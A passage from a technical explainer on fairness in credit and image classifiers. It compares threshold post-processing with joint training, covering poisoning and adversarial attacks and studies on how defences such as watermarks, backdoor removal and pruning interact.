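Equalized odds adds a term for applicants who would default, but the expression stays linear in $r$, so thresholds still work. If the model predicts less well for one group, making both error rates exactly equal across groups can require the lender to worsen its decisions about the other group by deciding some cases at random. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of 0.05 makes random decisions unnecessary.

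Cruz and Hardt also explain why unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model. If 70% of the men and 70% of the women with a score of 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score, the most accurate threshold is the same for both groups:

$$t=\frac{c_{\text{approve}}}{c_{\text{approve}}+c_{\text{refuse}}}$$

The two costs come from wrongly approving and wrongly refusing someone. If they are equal, $t$ is 0.5. If a bad loan costs four times as much as a missed good one, $t$ is 0.8. Ordinary training tends to produce scores of this kind.

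### When the scores are not good enough

The argument fails if the first stage can't produce good estimates. In the earlier example from Woodworth and colleagues, a first model that can use only one input uses sex rather than the credit record. The second stage can then only give everyone a score of 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. A model trained for fairness from the start would use the credit record and have a squared error of 0.16.

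A softer restriction does less damage. If the model can use both inputs but the total size of its weights is limited, the best fair model in the same example has an error of at most 0.2425. The guaranteed advantage over the staged model is then less than 0.01, though the true advantage could be larger.

Cruz and Hardt found no such failure in their data. They think this is because gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, comes close to the best possible estimates on large tables. The most accurate model on every census task used gradient boosting. They did not test images or text, and they suggest that smaller datasets could produce worse estimates.

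Many experiments on fairness and robustness use logistic regression, a restricted kind of model, so thresholds have a weaker theoretical basis there. The proof for nearly perfect estimates also doesn't apply after adversarial training, which moves scores away from the best estimates for unaltered inputs.

### Thresholds under attack

Poisoned data can mislead the threshold stage as well as the first stage. Post-processing had the largest fairness gap under the strongest attacks by Chang and colleagues, but it did about as well as the strictest method that acts during training when the poisoning was weaker or had a different aim:

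| Poisoned records | Gap, strict limit in training | Gap, post-processing |
|---|---|---|
| Random records with flipped labels | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Random hard examples | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Attack on accuracy, real labels | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Attack on accuracy, some labels flipped | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Weaker attack on accuracy and fairness, real labels | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Same, some labels flipped | 0.12 | 0.13 |

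Each difference in this table is smaller than the variation between the 100 runs, so post-processing seems especially vulnerable only to an attack designed to widen the fairness gap. Even that vulnerability could arise partly because post-processing requires exact equality.

Chang and colleagues chose the post-processing rule using the same poisoned data they used to train the model. A lender with a few thousand trusted records could use those to set the thresholds instead. The attacker could still make the scores less informative, but could no longer make an unfair pair of thresholds look fair. The staged pipelines that Roh and colleagues compared with FR-Train used trusted records to clean the data, and none ended by setting thresholds.

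On two of Chai and Wang's four datasets, adjusting decision thresholds after adversarial training gave a smaller parity gap on manipulated inputs than joint training did. Adjusting thresholds can't undo what adversarial training achieved, although it can put more people close to a threshold.

The lender could take this into account by choosing thresholds on attacked scores. Suppose a woman would repay her loan, and an attacker can lower her score from 0.70 to 0.55. She is still approved at any threshold below 0.55. The attacker's best move is the same whatever the threshold, so the lender needs to attack each applicant's score only once. It can then search for the pair of thresholds with the best balance of robust accuracy and fairness.

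Such a pair may not be the best possible rule. Two applicants with the same chance of repaying may differ in how far an attacker can move their scores, so the best robust rule can depend on more than that chance and the applicant's sex. Neither Rivas and Frank nor Sun and colleagues compared their joint methods with this kind of pipeline.

### Improving standard training first

For images, tuning the first stage can matter more than adding a fairness method. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared fairness methods and general training techniques on seven image datasets, including faces and skin lesions. They first tuned standard training carefully, then chose the model whose accuracy for each group was closest to the best that any of the resulting models reached for that group.

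They then looked for methods that narrowed the gap without making any group worse off. If the standard model is correct for 90% of men and 84% of women, a model with 91% and 87% passes. A model with 88% and 86% fails because it narrows the gap but is less accurate for men. Most of the fairness methods did not do significantly better than standard training once the researchers took accuracy into account.

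Only a method that trains on altered copies of the images consistently narrowed fairness gaps without reducing accuracy. The choice of optimiser and learning rate also clearly affected fairness, while network depth mattered less. Tan and colleagues note that many earlier papers fixed such settings for all methods, which can make a fairness method look better than it is.

Their comparison included a two-stage method from Kirichenko and colleagues. The first stage trains the whole network as usual. The second freezes everything except the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction, and retrains that layer on data with a better balance of groups. Retraining one layer takes little compute, but it works only if the frozen features already contain the information needed for a fairer prediction.

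Retraining the last layer could also preserve some adversarial robustness. If $h(x)$ is the list of features for input $x$ and $w$ is the list of weights in the last layer, an attack $\delta$ can change the score by at most

$$\left|w\cdot\left(h(x+\delta)-h(x)\right)\right|\le\|w\|\,\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|$$

Stage two changes only the weights $w$. If an attack can move the features by a distance of 0.5 and the weights have length 2, the score can move by at most 1. If retraining increases the length to 3, the limit rises to 1.5. A developer could therefore limit the length of the weights in stage two. This doesn't guarantee the same robust accuracy, because people's scores may also move closer to the threshold.

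### Predicting whether stages will interfere

Testing every pipeline takes a lot of work. *Cascaded Debiasing* (2022) needed 50 combinations to cover two- and three-stage pipelines built from nine fairness methods, and it ran them all with default settings. A rule that identified bad combinations in advance would save much of this effort.

Duddu and colleagues propose such a rule, called DEF\CON, for combining two defences without modifying either:

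1. If both defences act in the same stage, DEF\CON predicts a conflict when the later one changes the whole model or dataset, because this can overwrite the earlier one.
2. If they act in different stages, it predicts a conflict only when the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes.

The second case applies to some *watermarks*, which are hidden patterns that let a developer prove ownership of a model. The developer trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains the pattern. An attacker who poisons the training data can plant a *backdoor* in the same way, so a later step that removes backdoors may also remove the watermark.

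Duddu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of defences on photographs of faces and images of clothing. After they tuned the settings, 23 worked and seven conflicted. DEF\CON correctly classified all 23 that worked and five of the seven that conflicted. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 86%, compared with 36% for the simpler rule that defences are compatible if they act in different stages.

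This comparison makes DEF\CON look better than it is, because always predicting success would have scored 50%. All five conflicts it detected were between a watermark and a method for removing backdoors. The two it missed are more relevant to fairness and robustness. In one, fair training stopped a later check for stolen models from working, possibly by moving the decision boundary.

In the other case, adversarial training came first, followed by *pruning*, which removes parameters to disable backdoors. Pruning cut robust accuracy from 77% to 46% on the clothing images and from 37% to zero on the faces. Changing the settings didn't fix this. DEF\CON missed the problem because it checks for overwriting only when both defences act in the same stage.

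The results for fairness are more encouraging. The models had to predict whether a person in a photograph was under 30, and the table gives the equalized odds gap between the sexes in percentage points:

| Defences, in order | Accuracy | Gap | Result for the other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 28.1 | Backdoor works on 100% of images |
| Fair training | 76.9% | 10.9 | – |
| Fair training, pruning | 66.7% | 2.7 | Backdoor works on 20% |
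| Fair training, pruning, explanations | 69.4% | 8.1 | Backdoor works on 0.1% |
| Watermark in the data, fair training | 79.0% | 0.0 | Watermark works |
| Fair training, watermark in the answers | 77.0% | 7.9 | Watermark works |
| Fair training, check for stolen models | 78.7% | 7.5 | Check fails |
| Fair training, explanations | 80.5% | 12.6 | Explanations work |

Models stayed fair after every later stage. Pruning after fair training came closest to a fair and robust pipeline. It kept the fairness gap small and greatly weakened the backdoor, but accuracy was ten points lower than with fair training alone, a drop similar to the one Duddu and colleagues found when they pruned an ordinary model. The backdoor's average success rate of 20% is also misleading, because the large variation between the five runs suggests that pruning removed the backdoor almost completely in four runs and failed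 completely in one.

Chance affects these figures a lot. Neither explanations nor the check for stolen models changes the model, yet the gap is 12.6 with explanations and 7.5 with the check. The gap of exactly zero after watermarking is also hard to believe for a model with 79% accuracy, and may come from how the team measured it.

These experiments left out the most relevant pairs. Duddu and colleagues did not test together any two defences that both act during training, such as fair training and adversarial training. DEF\CON would predict a conflict if one followed the other. The researchers also excluded data cleaning, because earlier research had found it unreliable against attackers, and fairness post-processing, because it didn't work on their images.

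DEF\CON would predict no conflict for a robust model with adjusted thresholds, which fits Chai and Wang's results. It would also predict no conflict if the lender's files were cleaned before fair training. The second prediction could be wrong, because DEF\CON checks whether a later defence harms an earlier one, but not whether the cleaning removed records that fair training needs.

In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs combinations of tools instead of predicting the outcome, and used it to test more than 700 combinations of 11 tools on CIFAR-10. Their results confirm that adversarial training conflicts with later backdoor removal. But separate stages can also help each other: removing unusual images before adversarial training considerably improved both robust accuracy and outlier detection.

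Order mattered even within one stage. When the developer removed outliers and added a watermark before adversarial training, swapping these two steps changed the watermark's detection rate by more than 5%. Neither DEF\CON nor the simpler rule measures the size of these effects.

The combinations that Sharma and colleagues discuss in detail include no fairness tool, and CIFAR-10 has no protected groups to test one on.

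### Practical reasons to train in stages

A developer may prefer separate stages even if joint training could produce a slightly better model, partly because the same model can then serve several purposes. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (Jang, Shi and Wang, 2021) describes a threshold method that needs only a model's output probabilities, so it works with many kinds of model, including those already trained for fairness. A lender that buys its model from another company can use such a method without access to the model's parameters.

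*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) notes that its method's decisions don't stay fair if the developer changes the acceptance rate. Suppose the lender's thresholds approve 90% of both the men and the women who would repay. To lend less, the lender raises both thresholds by 0.1, which refuses six more of the 60 men and eight more of the 40 women who would repay. Their approval rates fall to 80% and 70%, so the lender has to repeat the second stage.

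Tools from different sources may not fit together. Of the 35 defences that Sharma and colleagues examined, 11 had no public code and six others had errors that the team couldn't fix. One tool produced a list of suspect records instead of a cleaned dataset, so the team had to add a step to delete those records.

Cruz and Hardt needed only a few seconds to set thresholds once they had the model's scores. Two of the fairness methods that act during training took ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary training. A third, FairGBM, took only slightly longer, so joint training need not be slow.

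The savings could be larger with adversarial training, which is slow. Rivas and Frank needed 30 runs to test five parity budgets. With thresholds, they could have tested all five using six adversarially trained models, one for each combination of model type and random seed. A constrained second stage would save less because it needs a new run for each budget.

A staged pipeline is easier to audit because each stage leaves results that an auditor can check separately. The auditor can see which files the lender deleted, how many belonged to women who repaid, and what thresholds it applied. In joint training, the weights on records and goals may change at every step, so the effect of each is harder to trace.

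Thresholds can still be hard to justify to an applicant. *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* (2019) proves that even with perfect estimates, a group's best threshold can move back and forth as the fairness limit loosens. The lender might approve someone under a strict limit, refuse them under a looser one, and approve them again under an even looser one. Deciding some cases at random is at least as hard to explain.

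An audit also needs enough people from every group. Woodworth and colleagues give a number of records that is sufficient to tell a perfectly fair model from one with an equalized odds gap of at least $\alpha$, with a chance of error below $\delta$:

$$n>\frac{16\ln(32/\delta)}{\alpha^2P_{\min}}$$

$P_{\min}$ is the share of records in the smallest combination of group and outcome. If women who repaid make up 2% of the records, the formula gives about 517,000 records to detect a gap of 0.1 with 95% confidence. The formula is cautious, and fewer records would often be enough. But with only 20 such women, a measured true-positive rate of 90% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Small samples affect audits of jointly trained models just as much, and they also limit how accurately a lender can set thresholds.

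Using a separate threshold for each group requires knowing a protected attribute, such as a person's sex or race, for every decision, while a jointly trained model may need it only during training. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* also covers post-processing without the attribute, but found that fairness was usually greater with it.

Staging is more convenient when only a few people may see the protected attribute, because one team can train the model without it and another can then use it to correct the decisions. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) follows this approach, but its second stage uses a version of the attribute that has been altered to protect privacy.

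Treating the altered attribute as the real one would leave the model unfair. Suppose equal numbers of men and women would repay, and the lender records a random quarter of them under the wrong sex. If the model approves 90% of these men and 70% of these women, the approval rates are 85% for those recorded as men and 75% for those recorded as women, so the gap appears to be 10 points instead of 20. Because the lender knows the error rate, it can calculate the true gap by dividing the apparent gap by 0.5, the share of correct records minus the share of incorrect ones. The second stage can then aim for fairness between the real groups.
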